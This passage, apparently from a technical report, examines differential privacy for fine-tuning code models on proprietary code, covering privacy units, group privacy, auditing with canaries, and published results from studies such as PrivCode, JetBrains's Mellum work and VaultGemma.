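The unit that DP protects varies widely between published models. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff* reports that VaultGemma, a Google model pre-trained with DP, protects sequences of 1,024 tokens. Some of the paper's own fine-tuning runs protect sequences of 512 tokens, and others protect whole Wikipedia articles. A 10,000-token source file would span about ten of VaultGemma's units.

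A secret that occurs in several records gets a weaker guarantee, by a rule called group privacy. If a passage occurs in *k* records, hiding it means hiding the removal of all *k*, and the definition has to be applied once for each. A procedure that is (ε, δ)-DP for one record is therefore DP for a group of *k* with

ε_group = *k*ε and δ_group = δ × (e^(*k*ε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

With ε = 1 and *k* = 4, the group's epsilon is 4 and its delta is 31 times larger. At a 1% false positive rate, the cap on an attacker's true positive rate rises from 2.7% to 55%. These figures are upper limits. In a later version of their work, Chua and colleagues replaced the simple formula with a tighter calculation for DP-SGD. The guarantee for a group can therefore weaken by less than a factor of *k*, but a firm can't assume so without doing that calculation.

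File headers are the clearest example in code, because many firms put the same block of comments at the top of every file. If 1,000 files share a header and the unit is the file, a nominal ε of 1 becomes 1,000 for the header, which is no meaningful protection. This matters if the header names an unannounced product or an internal server, but hardly at all if it is only a copyright notice. The guarantee is also weaker for a helper function that developers have pasted into forty files, and for a password that appears in both a configuration file and a test.

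Cutting long files into overlapping windows repeats code in the training data even when the source has no duplicates. Developers overlap the windows so that the model sees code near a boundary in context. Catal and colleagues used windows of 1,024 tokens with a "stride" of 256, but their paper doesn't make clear what "stride" means. If it is the step from the start of one window to the start of the next, most tokens fall in four windows. If it is the overlap between consecutive windows, the step is 768 and no token falls in more than two. The overlap reading is more likely, because Catal and colleagues trained with a library built on Hugging Face's software, and Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* documentation defines stride as the number of overlapping tokens.

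At a stated ε of 1, a password that appears in two windows has an ε of 2, and the cap at 1% false positives is 7.4%. If it appears in four windows, the cap is 55%. The average file in their dataset has about 1,900 tokens, so it spans roughly three windows on the overlap reading and five on the step reading, and the guarantee for a whole file is also weaker than stated. The firm can avoid the problem by cutting files into windows that don't overlap, or by computing ε for the whole file.

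### Snippet, file, repository or developer

| Unit | What one record hides | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Snippet | One function or window of text | Code that recurs in other snippets; an algorithm longer than one snippet |
| File | Everything in one file, however often it repeats there | Code copied into other files; a design split across modules |
| Repository | Everything in one project | Code copied between projects |
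| Developer | Everything one person wrote | A secret that several people wrote |

For code, the usual choice of record is the snippet. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2026) treat each snippet as an indivisible record in *PrivCode*, a system that generates synthetic code under DP. They argue that correlations within code matter little, partly because snippets are short and modular and partly because DP holds regardless of the structure inside a record. The second reason is sound for a secret contained in one snippet, but it doesn't cover a secret that spans several. Business rules often do, with one function setting a rate, another applying it and a third testing the result.

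*PrivCode* also treats each snippet's prompt as public. In code completion, the prompt is the function's signature and the comment describing its task. A comment in `late_fee` explaining that partners pay a lower rate would therefore get no protection. *PrivCode++* argues that prompts may also contain sensitive information in realistic settings, and extends the protection to them.

The file is a better unit for passwords and self-contained algorithms, provided that the firm has removed copies. It fails for a trade secret spread over many files. If a pricing engine occupies 30 files in one repository, file-level DP at ε = 1 guarantees only ε = 30 for the whole engine by the simple formula, which is too weak to be useful. Repository-level DP suits this kind of secret because it covers the whole engine at the stated epsilon. If the engine's code is spread over several repositories, the firm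 should count them as one record.

Treating each repository as a record leaves far fewer records. In a batch of 512 snippets, one snippet supplies at most 1/512 of the average gradient. Catal and colleagues had 25 repositories. Even if every one entered every batch, each would supply up to 1/25, so the same noise multiplier would leave about 20 times as much noise in the average, and there would be no privacy amplification from sampling. A firm with thousands of repositories has enough records for this approach. A firm that keeps all its code in one repository can't use the repository as the unit, because DP would then hide everything the model was meant to learn. It would have to divide the code into projects and treat each as a record.

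Treating the developer as the unit makes sense when the aim is to protect employees or customers whose code the firm has collected. It is a poor fit for trade secrets, which are usually written by a team. Shared authorship also makes the unit hard to define. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating synthetic data with DP, describes the same problem with emails, where one thread may concern many people. The simple solution is to assign each email to its sender alone. The equivalent for code would be to assign each file to one author, but the other authors' guarantees would then not cover the lines they wrote in that file. The guide recommends protecting users or larger units where possible, but warns that very large units make DP much more difficult.

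Chua and colleagues compared two ways to protect units larger than a single email. They used emails from the company Enron and treated each sender as a unit. The average sender had written 13 of the training emails and one had written 5,049, so protecting each email separately would have protected senders very unevenly.

The simpler method keeps at most *k* emails from each sender and adds enough noise to hide a group of *k* emails. A larger *k* gives the model more varied data but needs more noise. The best *k* tested was 5 at ε = 1 and 10 at ε = 8. The alternative, user-wise DP-SGD, samples senders instead of emails, averages each sender's gradients and clips that average, so a sender contributes at most *C* however much they wrote. It works best when the program joins each sender's emails and draws random chunks from the combined text. A firm could treat each repository the way these methods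 treat a sender.

User-wise DP-SGD did slightly better than the simpler method, with a perplexity of 33.36 compared with 33.50 at ε = 1 (lower is better). Ordinary fine-tuning reached about 19, so using DP affected perplexity far more than the choice between the two methods. The model was GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards, so the gap between private and ordinary fine-tuning is little evidence of how much a modern code model would lose.

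### Mistakes that weaken the guarantee

Ordinary training software shuffles the data and splits it into batches of fixed size, so every record appears exactly once in each pass. The standard accountant assumes Poisson sampling, in which each record enters each batch independently at random. If a firm uses that accountant for a shuffled run, the resulting epsilon doesn't describe the run, and the true one may be larger. The batch sizes in the training log are a quick check. Under Poisson sampling with an intended size of 512, the actual size typically varies by about 23 in either direction. If every batch holds exactly 512 records, the firm should check how the program drew them.

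Searching for good settings also uses the private data. Grigorenko and colleagues ran a grid search over five LoRA ranks and four values of epsilon (4, 30, 100 and 1,000), then chose rank 8 and ε = 30 as the best trade-off. The reported epsilon of about 30 covers only the final run. If the grid covered all 20 combinations, the epsilons add up to 5,670. This sum greatly overestimates the leak, because nobody outside the firm sees the other 19 models. But the choice of settings still depends on the private data, and the stated guarantee does not account for that. A firm can avoid this leak by choosing its settings on public code and training on the private code once.

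The paper also doesn't report delta or how many training examples came from each file. A code-completion dataset often has many examples per file, each with a different gap for the model to fill and much of the same surrounding code. If JetBrains built its 8 million examples this way, a function could appear in dozens of them.

Before training, the firm needs to count how many records contain each password, key or sensitive function. It can do this by searching the final training records, after any cutting into windows. The largest count is the *k* for the group formula. Removing duplicates harms the model less than adding noise to hide them, but a search for exact copies will miss near-duplicates with renamed variables.

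A vendor may advertise a small epsilon without the details a buyer needs to interpret it. NIST, the US standards agency, published guidelines in March 2025 to help organisations judge such claims. The guidelines give the example of a vendor who promises that re-identifying anyone in a database will be impossible, which DP does not guarantee. A claim of "ε = 1" for a code model might refer to a 512-token window, so the guarantee for a 5,000-token file would be roughly ε = 10. The buyer should also ask how the vendor defines neighbouring datasets, since some definitions add or remove a record and others replace one. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a guarantee of ε = 1 for adding or removing can be as weak as ε = 2 for replacement.

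### Auditing the real epsilon

Even a careful firm may have a bug in its training software, such as noise added at the wrong scale. An auditor attacks the training procedure with canaries and calculates the smallest epsilon consistent with the attack's success. If this lower bound exceeds the stated epsilon, the guarantee is false.

The direct method trains many models. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) sets out the steps: flip a coin before each run to decide whether the canary goes into the data, train, have the attacker guess the result, and count the errors. Rearranging the attacker's limit then gives

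ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate)

Suppose the tester trains 1,000 models, half of them with the canary. The attack flags 150 of the 500 models that had it and 5 of the 500 that didn't. The raw rates are 30% and 1%, which would give ε ≥ 3.4, but five false alarms are too few to estimate the false positive rate precisely. With 95% confidence limits, the true positive rate could be as low as 26% and the false positive rate as high as 2.3%, so the tester can claim only that ε is at least about 2.4.

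Fine-tuning a large model 1,000 times for an audit is impractical, so *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) plants many canaries in a single run. The tester flips a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, trains the model once, and scores every canary by how strongly the model seems to remember it. The tester then guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were included and the lowest-scoring ones were left out, and makes no guess about those in the middle.

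Suppose there are 1,000 canaries, the tester guesses on the 100 highest-scoring and the 100 lowest-scoring, and 180 of the 200 guesses are right. If the training satisfied ε = 1 with a negligible delta, each guess would be right at most 73% of the time, or about 146 times in 200, so 180 correct guesses would be very unlikely. To find a lower bound on epsilon, the tester finds the smallest accuracy that would produce 180 or more correct guesses at least 5% of the time. That is about 85.8%, and solving 1/(1 + e^−ε) = 0.858 gives ε ≈ 1.8. With 95% confidence, the real epsilon is at least 1.8, which contradicts a stated ε of 1 but is consistent with a stated ε of 4.

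The canary has to match the unit of privacy. Mitchell and colleagues planted ten copies of each canary, which is a sensible way to look for leaks. But when auditing the stated epsilon, ten copies in ten records form a group of ten, so a lower bound of 1.8 wouldn't contradict a claim of ε = 1 per record. The tester should either plant each canary once or compare the result with the group guarantee. Auditing a repository-level claim requires invented repositories, and few firms could plant enough of them for a precise result.

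An audit should use the canaries that the model memorises most easily, because the privacy guarantee is supposed to hold for every possible record. One kind in the study by Mitchell and colleagues repeats a pair of tokens 30 times. Each token occurs exactly once elsewhere in the fine-tuning data, but never next to the other in that order. Such a canary looks nothing like a password, and a model that leaks little about it may still leak passwords that appear in ten different files.

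A low audit result doesn't confirm the stated epsilon, because a stronger attack might have done better. Small audits also can't test weak guarantees. With 200 guesses, even a perfect score shows only that ε is at least 4.2. To refute a claim of ε = 10, the tester would need about 66,000 guesses, all correct, so no practical audit could test the JetBrains figure of 30.

One-run audits can also give a looser bound than many-run audits, as *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) acknowledges. To get more from a single run, *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) combines observations of the canaries throughout training, which gave a clear advantage in experiments. A firm can do this because it controls the training, whereas an outsider sees only the finished model. The usual accountant assumes an attacker who sees the model after every step, so an audit of the final model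 alone will often give an epsilon well below the stated one, even when the accounting is exact.

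## What differential privacy costs and prevents on code

The theory limits leakage for each epsilon, but it can't predict how much a model will still learn, so researchers have to train models to find out. Three groups have done this with code, and their results seem at first to conflict. Catal and colleagues found no significant loss of quality even at ε = 0.1, a very strict setting. Grigorenko and colleagues found a small loss at ε ≈ 30. Liu and colleagues tested direct DP fine-tuning at ε = 4 as a baseline for their *PrivCode* system, and three of their four models lost about 20 points on a standard benchmark.

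### Six models at three values of epsilon

Catal and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes each of CodeLlama-Python, CodeGen-Mono and DeepSeek-Coder, ranging from 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. They trained each model four times on the same Python repositories, once without differential privacy and once each at ε = 10, 1 and 0.1, with the snippet as the unit of privacy. They then ran their extraction test on all 24 fine-tuned models.

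Memorisation dropped sharply between ordinary fine-tuning and ε = 10, the weakest privacy setting tested, and only a little more at ε = 1 and 0.1. The formal guarantee at ε = 10 is loose, but it covers the worst possible attacker, who is far more capable than someone prompting a model with half a snippet. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which epsilons above 1,000 still hindered attempts to reconstruct training data.

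At ε = 10, differential privacy reduced memorisation by about 70% for licences and about 100% for import statements, but by only about 20% for control flow. This is the opposite of what a firm needs if it wants to hide its business rules. Catal and colleagues also write that the effect does not vary significantly between types of snippet, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

The 20% could mean that DP at this epsilon leaves most business logic exposed, or that much of what the test counted as memorised control flow was never memorised. Most of those matches were near matches, and short conditionals look alike across codebases. Catal and colleagues removed the snippets that the base model could already complete, but gave it only five random attempts at each. If a model has a one-in-ten chance per attempt of producing a near match without having seen the snippet, all five attempts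 fail 59% of the time. The snippet then stays in the test, and a lucky attempt by a fine-tuned model counts as memorisation. DP can't reduce these matches, because they don't come from the training data.

The study didn't run the same test on held-back code, which would show which reading is right. Until somebody does, a firm whose secrets are mostly conditions and thresholds shouldn't assume that ε = 10 protects them, and should test its own control flow.

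### Whether code quality fell

Catal and colleagues measured general ability with HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with tests. They scored it by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* generated solutions passes every test, with *k* set to 1, 5 and 10. They also built a benchmark of 45 problems in the same style from the repositories, and measured perplexity on the 20% of the code they held back. On both benchmarks the private models scored about as well as the ordinary ones, and sometimes better, but no difference was statistically significant. They conclude that DP preserves the ability to generate code and can even improve it.

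The statistical test could hardly have found a loss, because with six models it detects one only if every model gets worse. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the changes in the models' scores by size and calculates how often chance alone would give a pattern of gains and losses at least as lopsided. Six models allow 2⁶ = 64 patterns. The two most extreme are all losses and all gains, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. Suppose that DP lowered the scores of five models by 10 points each and raised the sixth model's score by one point. The p-value would be 4/64, or 0.063, which would not count as significant.

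Perplexity got worse in every model. Catal and colleagues report p = 0.031, the smallest value the test can give, for both the rise in perplexity and the fall in memorisation at ε = 1 and ε = 0.1. They claim no significant fall in memorisation at ε = 10, which suggests that at least one model memorised no less at that setting than after ordinary training.

The benchmarks are also small. For a model that solves half the problems, the 95% margin of error is about ±8 points on HumanEval and about ±15 on the 45-problem set, where each problem counts for 2.2 points.

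Catal and colleagues also took the 45 problems from code that every fine-tuned model had trained on, so the benchmark can't show whether a model learned something it could apply to a new file. If anything, it should favour the ordinary models, which memorise more. They did no better, which suggests that fine-tuning taught the models little that these problems measure. A private model that learned nothing from the repositories would look ideal in this study, because it would keep its HumanEval score and reproduce none of the private code. Perplexity is the only measure here that uses unseen code from the same repositories, and it got worse.

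The private runs also took more time and energy, but the differences between settings were not significant (p = 0.28 for time per epoch and 0.30 for energy), again with six models. Liu and colleagues report figures that suggest a bigger overhead. DP fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model took 2.08 hours and 38.2 gigabytes of GPU memory, compared with 1.13 hours and 32.4 gigabytes for ordinary fine-tuning on a dataset of the same size. They don't state whether the two runs made the same number of passes over the data, so the 1.8-fold difference in time is only a rough guide. Either way, a firm that can afford ordinary fine-tuning can probably afford DP fine-tuning.

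### The JetBrains result at epsilon 30

Grigorenko and colleagues tested their Mellum models on an internal Kotlin benchmark that none of the models had seen. This test is much closer to what a firm wants to know, since the fine-tuning data were also internal Kotlin code. They scored the completions in three ways. ChrF++ measures how many short runs of characters and words a completion shares with the original code. A language model rated each completion from 0 to 1. The "longest match" score depends on the longest run of lines that agree with the original code.

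The last column of the table gives the private model's improvement from fine-tuning as a share of the ordinary model's improvement.

| Measure | Starting model | Ordinary fine-tuning, 8 million examples | DP fine-tuning, 80,000 examples | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChrF++ | 69.3 | 75.3 | 74.8 | 92% |
| Model-judged quality | 0.676 | 0.753 | 0.730 | 70% |
| Longest match | 0.532 | 0.643 | 0.613 | 73% |

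Grigorenko and colleagues describe the loss as minimal and statistically insignificant. That is fair for ChrF++, where the reported margins of error overlap. On the other two measures the margins are far from overlapping, and more than a quarter of the gain is lost. ChrF++ is also the most forgiving of the three, because a call with one wrong argument still shares most of its characters with the right one. The stricter scores are probably a better guide for a developer who has to fix the argument.

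The experiment can't show how much of this loss comes from DP, because the private model saw only 1% as many examples and the researchers did not train an ordinary model on the same 80,000. If ordinary training on 80,000 examples would have done as well as training on 8 million, the noise and clipping caused the whole loss. If it would have scored the same 0.730 with the judge as the private model, the smaller dataset caused the whole loss. The researchers suggest that DP may have helped the model generalise by acting as a regulariser (something that discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely), but without the control this is a guess.

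The same gap affects the privacy result. The membership inference attack had an AUC of 0.606 against the private model, down from 0.901, and the researchers treat this as close to random guessing. But 80,000 examples in batches of 512 give only about 156 updates. An ordinary model with so few updates might also have been harder to attack, because training had changed it less.

The researchers also don't report the attack's true positive rate at a very low false positive rate. Since ε ≈ 30 gives almost no formal protection, that one AUC is the only evidence. They tried ε = 4 while searching for good settings but don't give its scores, and they leave stricter budgets to future work.

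### A much larger loss at epsilon 4

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned four open models with DP-SGD and LoRA at ε = 4 as a baseline for their own system. They trained on 15,310 pairs of programming tasks and solutions from a public collection that GPT-3.5 wrote, starting from snippets of open-source code. They scored the models by pass@1 on HumanEval. They also tested three of the models on Java, C++ and Rust versions of HumanEval, where they also scored the base models without fine-tuning.

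| Model | Python, ordinary | Python, DP | Java, base model | Java, ordinary | Java, DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 80.5 | 59.8 | 44.5 | 55.5 | 25.0 |
| CodeGemma-7B | 54.3 | 34.1 | 29.9 | 42.1 | 28.0 |
| CodeQwen1.5-7B | 64.0 | 44.5 | 35.4 | 54.3 | 32.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 60.4 | 54.9 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's drop in Python score under private training persisted when Liu and colleagues repeated the training, though the gap narrowed from 21 points to about 15. The ordinary model averaged 77.6 and the private one 62.8, with standard deviations of 3.2 and 4.3.

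They expected noise to damage syntax in particular, since code has strict rules that prose lacks. Their figures suggest syntax errors were a minor part of the problem. On HumanEval, 4.9% of the private Qwen model's solutions failed to compile, compared with none of the ordinary model's. So about 5 of the 21 lost points came from code that didn't compile, and the other 16 from code that compiled but gave wrong answers.

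The Java results are more worrying because all three private models did worse than the models they started from, and Qwen lost almost half its score. Rust showed the same pattern, with Qwen falling from 47.0 to 22.0. In C++ the private models beat the base models, but two of the base models had scored 0.0 and 0.6, probably because they answered in a form the tests rejected, a problem that even noisy training can fix.

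This result should be treated with some caution, because researchers have little reason to tune a baseline as carefully as their own method. The run was also long for such a small dataset. It used 2,000 updates with about 128 examples each, so each example came up about 17 times, and every update added noise to the weights. Damage on this scale isn't inevitable. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* compared private and ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia topics the base model had already learned in pre-training, and found no significant difference between the two methods.

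### Why the results disagree

HumanEval includes tasks such as writing a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are close together. A good base model can do this before any fine-tuning. Such a benchmark can therefore show a loss in performance from DP only if ordinary fine-tuning would have raised the score and DP prevents that, or if the noise damages abilities the model already had.

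The two studies that used HumanEval differ in how much ordinary fine-tuning improved the score. Liu and colleagues started from models that had not been trained to follow instructions and fine-tuned them on thousands of tasks with solutions, which is close to what the benchmark tests. Ordinary fine-tuning helped a lot (by 11 points in Java for Qwen), so DP had a large gain to reduce. Catal and colleagues trained on raw files from 25 repositories, which teach very little about HumanEval problems. There was hardly any gain for DP to reduce, and the run with the milder DP setting did no visible damage.

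Neither result shows whether a privately trained model learns the firm's own interfaces and conventions, which is what the firm wants to know. HumanEval contains nothing like IBM's in-house logging call.

The closest test of whether a model can learn new knowledge under differential privacy uses Wikipedia articles instead of code. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff* fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model whose training data end in 2020, on about 20,000 articles, including 124 about AI, mostly on products that did not exist in 2020. The model then wrote articles on those AI topics, and a program split each one into single claims and checked them against the real article. The base model got 32.9% of its claims right, and ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 37.7%. With differential privacy, the score was 33.8% at ε = 16, which keeps about a fifth of the gain, and 31.6% at ε = 8, slightly below the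 base model. On science topics, where pre-training had already covered many of the concepts, the private models kept a little over a third of the gain.

When the private models had failed to learn something, they wrote false statements instead of leaving it out, often repeating the same one. In code, this would look like a call to a nonexistent internal function with a plausible name, or a call to an internal function with an argument that another library uses.

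On many science topics, the model trained at ε = 16 had lower perplexity than the ordinary model but got fewer facts right. This fits with Catal and colleagues' finding that perplexity and pass@k moved differently, so a firm shouldn't rely on perplexity to judge whether a private model has learned its conventions.

The same researchers varied how often a fact appeared in the training data, and found that it had to recur several times before a private model learned it. At stricter settings, the model didn't learn facts even at the highest frequencies they tried. The arithmetic of DP-SGD shows why. Liu and colleagues used a noise multiplier of 0.77 and 2,000 updates. At those settings, an example that enters about 17 batches can push the weights by at most 17 clipping norms. The noise in any one direction accumulates over the run to about 0.77 × √2,000, or 34 clipping norms, which is twice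 the most that one example can contribute. Ten examples pushing in the same direction can reach 170, five times the noise, so the model can learn what they have in common. Real gradients don't align perfectly and the optimiser rescales them, so the number needed in practice is higher.

The noise affects a repeated secret the same way as a repeated convention, though, so a model can still learn a password that appears in ten files. This is one more reason to remove duplicates and scan for credentials before training.

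A firm can measure how much DP reduces model quality on its own code by repeating the calculation in the Mellum table with better controls. It needs a benchmark of held-back code that uses internal interfaces, scored on something that matters to developers, such as whether every required argument of a call is right. It should score the base model, a private model, and an ordinary model trained on the same number of examples. If the ordinary model barely beats the base model, the benchmark is testing the wrong thing and can't show the effect of private training. The firm should repeat each kind of training several times, because the scores of identically trained models varied by several points in repeated runs by Liu and colleagues.

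### Sharing a little between private projects

One option for reducing DP's drawbacks is to apply it to fewer parameters. In *NoEsis*, Romijnders, Laskaridis and colleagues consider an organisation whose departments may not see one another's private data but would all benefit from a shared model. Their method first trains 32 "prompt tokens", vectors placed in front of every input, on everyone's data with DP at ε = 1 and the document as the unit of privacy. These tokens amount to about 25,000 numbers, so few values need noise. In the second stage, each department's own LoRA matrices are trained on its data without DP. Each department then receives the shared prompt tokens and only its own matrices.

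They tested this on next-token prediction in code, using programming languages to represent departments. The data consisted of 100,000 Python files, 12,934 Java files and 2,000 Go files. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | Python | Java | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate LoRA matrices, nothing shared | 68.3 | 60.2 | 64.2 |
| One shared set of LoRA matrices, all with DP | 48.2 | 36.2 | 27.2 |
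| Whole model fine-tuned with DP | 36.1 | 23.5 | 18.3 |
| Shared prompt tokens with DP, separate LoRA without | 69.1 | 61.2 | 66.5 |

The hybrid gained one point or less in the two larger languages and 2.4 in Go, which had the least data of its own. On average, this was 84% of the gain from sharing without any privacy protection. Applying DP to everything at ε = 1 lowered performance by 20 points or more, a much larger loss than Catal and colleagues reported at the same epsilon. However, these models had to learn the task under DP, whereas HumanEval mostly tested what models had learned in pre-training.

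The researchers also attacked the models across departments. An attacker with access to the Go version tried to work out which Java files had been in the training data. The attack's AUC was 0.654 without DP on the shared part and 0.557 with it. At a 1% false positive rate, the attack identified 2.6% of the training files without DP and 1.4% with it. Attacks on Python and Go files were near chance even without DP, so the method was protecting against a fairly weak leak.

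This design suits a firm whose contractor can use the completion tool but may not open every project. The firm would treat each project as a department and give the contractor only the matrices for permitted projects. Code has no protection within a project, because DP doesn't cover the second stage, and anyone who can query a project's matrices can try to extract its code. The design also relies on ordinary access control to give each user the right matrices. The test model had only 220 million parameters, and three programming languages differ more than three projects at one firm, so the benefit of sharing could be quite different in practice.

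### What larger scale changes

McKenna and colleagues at Google trained language models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at many noise levels, then fitted curves to predict the best way to use a given budget, including amounts of data and computation far beyond those of any fine-tuning project. Training with DP favours much smaller models. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model in their analysis has about 100 million parameters, against about 10 billion for ordinary training. The private model also needs far more text for its size, typically 1,000 to 100,000 training tokens per parameter, where the usual rule for ordinary training is 20.

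Extra computing power eventually stops reducing the error. With 100 million records and ε = 1, this happens at around 10²⁰ operations and a model of 114 million parameters, after which only more records or a larger epsilon helps. Raising epsilon helps less than it might seem to, since even at ε = 1,000 the best training settings were closer to those for ε = 1 than to those for ordinary training. Training a billion-parameter model well at ε ≈ 10 would take data from an estimated one billion people.

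Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, used these results to train a billion-parameter model from scratch at ε = 2, with sequences of 1,024 tokens as the unit of privacy. The average batch held about 518,000 sequences. Relative to the clipping norm, the noise in each entry of the average gradient was about 450 times smaller than in the JetBrains run. Epsilon could stay low despite the large batches because the 13 trillion training tokens made about 13 billion sequences, so each batch contained only one sequence in 25,000, compared with one example in 156 in the JetBrains run.

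The researchers then gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it produced the next 50, exactly or with up to 10% of the text changed. They detected no memorisation, whereas every Gemma model trained without DP showed some.

Differential privacy greatly reduced VaultGemma's performance. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 11.2%, against 39.8% for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size and 6.0% for GPT-2, which came out in 2019. On grade-school science questions it scored 51.8%, about the same as GPT-2 and almost 20 points below the ordinary Gemma. The researchers estimated the gap at roughly five years of progress.

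A firm can't reach this scale by spending more, because it lacks the records. At about ten tokens a line, the 13 million lines in IBM's larger repository would make roughly 250,000 sequences of 512 tokens, and treating each file or project as one record would leave far fewer. The firm can, however, start from a public base model that can already program. That changes the problem considerably, since fine-tuning only has to add the firm's conventions, but McKenna and colleagues studied only pre-training and left fine-tuning to future work. Nobody has yet published similar curves for fine-tuning, which a firm with 250,000 records could use to choose a model size and estimate the epsilon at which the model starts to learn the conventions.

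The scaling results suggest one improvement that needs no extra noise or updates. JetBrains's description of a single pass over the data implies that it drew its batches from a fixed subset of 80,000 examples. If so, drawing them from all 8 million would have made each example a hundred times less likely to enter any given batch, which would have lowered epsilon.

Private fine-tuning also does not protect code that the base model was already trained on. *VaultGemma* warns that the word "private" can give a false sense of security, because DP fine-tuning covers only the fine-tuning data and does not erase what the model memorised earlier. Most firms use a base model trained on other people's public data, so the warning matters mainly for a firm that pre-trained its own model on internal code and now wants to add DP at the last stage, or one whose repository was briefly public when somebody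 scraped it. The first firm would have to start again from a base model not trained on that code. The second should include the base model in its extraction tests.

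## Other ways to learn from private code without exposing it

Direct DP fine-tuning hurts a large model because the noise affects every trained parameter. *PrivCode*, which Liu and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, is designed to keep the noise away from the large model. A small model trains on the private code with DP and then generates synthetic code. The large model trains normally on that synthetic code and does not train on the private snippets.

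### A small private model that teaches a larger one

In the main experiment, the procedure had five steps:

1. Fine-tune Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small open model, on about 20,000 pairs of task descriptions and code solutions, using DP-SGD. The run makes 100 updates and ends at ε = 4, with each solution as one record.
2. Give the small model about 55,500 task descriptions and have it write a solution to each.
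3. Run every solution in a sandbox and discard those that fail. This left 31,644 solutions, or 57%.
4. Have another model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, describe each surviving solution in words. Compare that description with the original task using BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, and discard the solution if it scores below 0.88. This "round-trip" check left 15,311 solutions, just over a quarter of the total.
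5. Fine-tune a model of about 7 billion parameters on the surviving pairs, with no clipping or noise.

The first step also includes a penalty that protects syntax. A parser picks out the structural tokens in each snippet, such as `def`, and the penalty grows as the model's probabilities for those tokens diverge from a frozen copy's. Liu and colleagues give a sound argument that the penalty does not weaken privacy, which is that it is part of the loss, so DP-SGD clips its gradient and adds noise to it along with the rest. They also argue that structural tokens are public, but this argument is weak because the private snippet determines which structural tokens appear and in what order.

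Steps 2 to 5 cost no further privacy, because of a property of DP called post-processing. Let *M* be the training of the small model, and let *f* be everything that happens afterwards, up to the finished large model. Take any set *S* of possible large models, and let *T* be the set of small models that *f* turns into a member of *S*. The large model falls in *S* exactly when the small model falls in *T*, so

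Pr[*f*(*M*(*D*)) ∈ *S*] = Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *T*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *T*] + δ = e^ε × Pr[*f*(*M*(*D′*)) ∈ *S*] + δ

This is the definition of (ε, δ)-DP for the large model. Although *f* also uses random numbers, the inequality holds for every fixed choice of them and therefore on average.

The proof holds only if *f* does not use the private data, and a firm could easily break that condition in step 3. Synthetic code that calls an in-house library will crash unless the sandbox contains the library. If the firm installs it, the filter depends on private code and the proof no longer applies. Without it, the filter discards the examples that show how to use in-house interfaces. In the runs by Liu and colleagues, between a quarter and a third of the failures were "environment errors", a category that includes missing dependencies. The firm could instead install a dummy version of the library that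 contains only the function names and arguments the firm is willing to reveal.

### What the detour recovers

Liu and colleagues tested four large models at ε = 4. The table gives their average pass@1 scores on three benchmarks that state each task as an instruction.

| Benchmark | Ordinary fine-tuning | Direct DP fine-tuning | *PrivCode* |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (beginners' exercises) | 71.3 | 59.6 | 71.0 |
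| HumanEval (short functions) | 64.8 | 48.3 | 54.3 |
| BigCodeBench (realistic tasks with varied function calls) | 33.7 | 25.1 | 26.1 |

*PrivCode* recovered almost all the performance that direct DP had lost on MBPP, about a third on HumanEval and about an eighth on BigCodeBench. The researchers describe its performance as close to that of models trained without privacy protection, but this is true only on MBPP, the easiest benchmark. BigCodeBench most closely matches a firm's needs, because in-house code consists largely of calls to particular functions. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 22.9 on BigCodeBench with *PrivCode* and 39.0 with ordinary fine-tuning.

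Still, *PrivCode* avoided the worst damage of direct DP. In Java, where direct DP had almost halved the Qwen model's score, *PrivCode* raised it from 44.5 to 57.3. In Rust, the score fell slightly, from 47.0 to 44.5.

These scores don't show how much the large model learned from the private code. The small model could already program, so its 55,500 answers to public tasks would have been useful training data even without the private training. Liu and colleagues tested four reduced versions of *PrivCode*, but all of them kept the private training. The same arithmetic as for direct DP suggests that the small model learned little from rare patterns. Over the run, one example could move the weights by about 1.3 clipping norms, while the accumulated noise was about 6.3, so roughly five examples would have to push in the same direction to match the noise.

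A firm can run the missing control cheaply by repeating steps 2 to 5 with the untrained small model. If the resulting large model does as well as the original on the firm's own code, the private training added nothing and the firm can skip it.

The whole pipeline took about 4.6 hours, compared with 2.1 for direct DP fine-tuning. The round-trip check used 79 gigabytes of GPU memory, the most of any step, because it runs a 70-billion-parameter model. A firm could send the synthetic snippets to an outside service for this step without weakening the DP guarantee, because this counts as post-processing.

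### Five canaries

To test for leaks, Liu and colleagues planted five canaries (an invented email address, name, IP address, password and username) in the code solutions of a dataset rich in personal information. They repeated each canary 5, 10 or 100 times, prompted the trained models with tasks from a separate test set, and searched the output. The leakage rate is the share of the five canaries that appeared at least once. Without DP, the average rate across the four models was 15% at 5 repetitions, 65% at 10 and 75% at 100. With DP at ε = 4, it was 0% at all three repetition counts.

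With only five canaries, the true leakage rate could still be as high as 45% (at 95% confidence) even when none leaks. The tests on four large models are not independent, because they all used the same five strings.

The prompts were also a weak test of leakage. They asked for code of the same general kind as the canary snippets, whereas an extraction test would supply the beginning of a snippet. An attacker who knows how the firm's configuration files begin would prompt the model with those opening lines.

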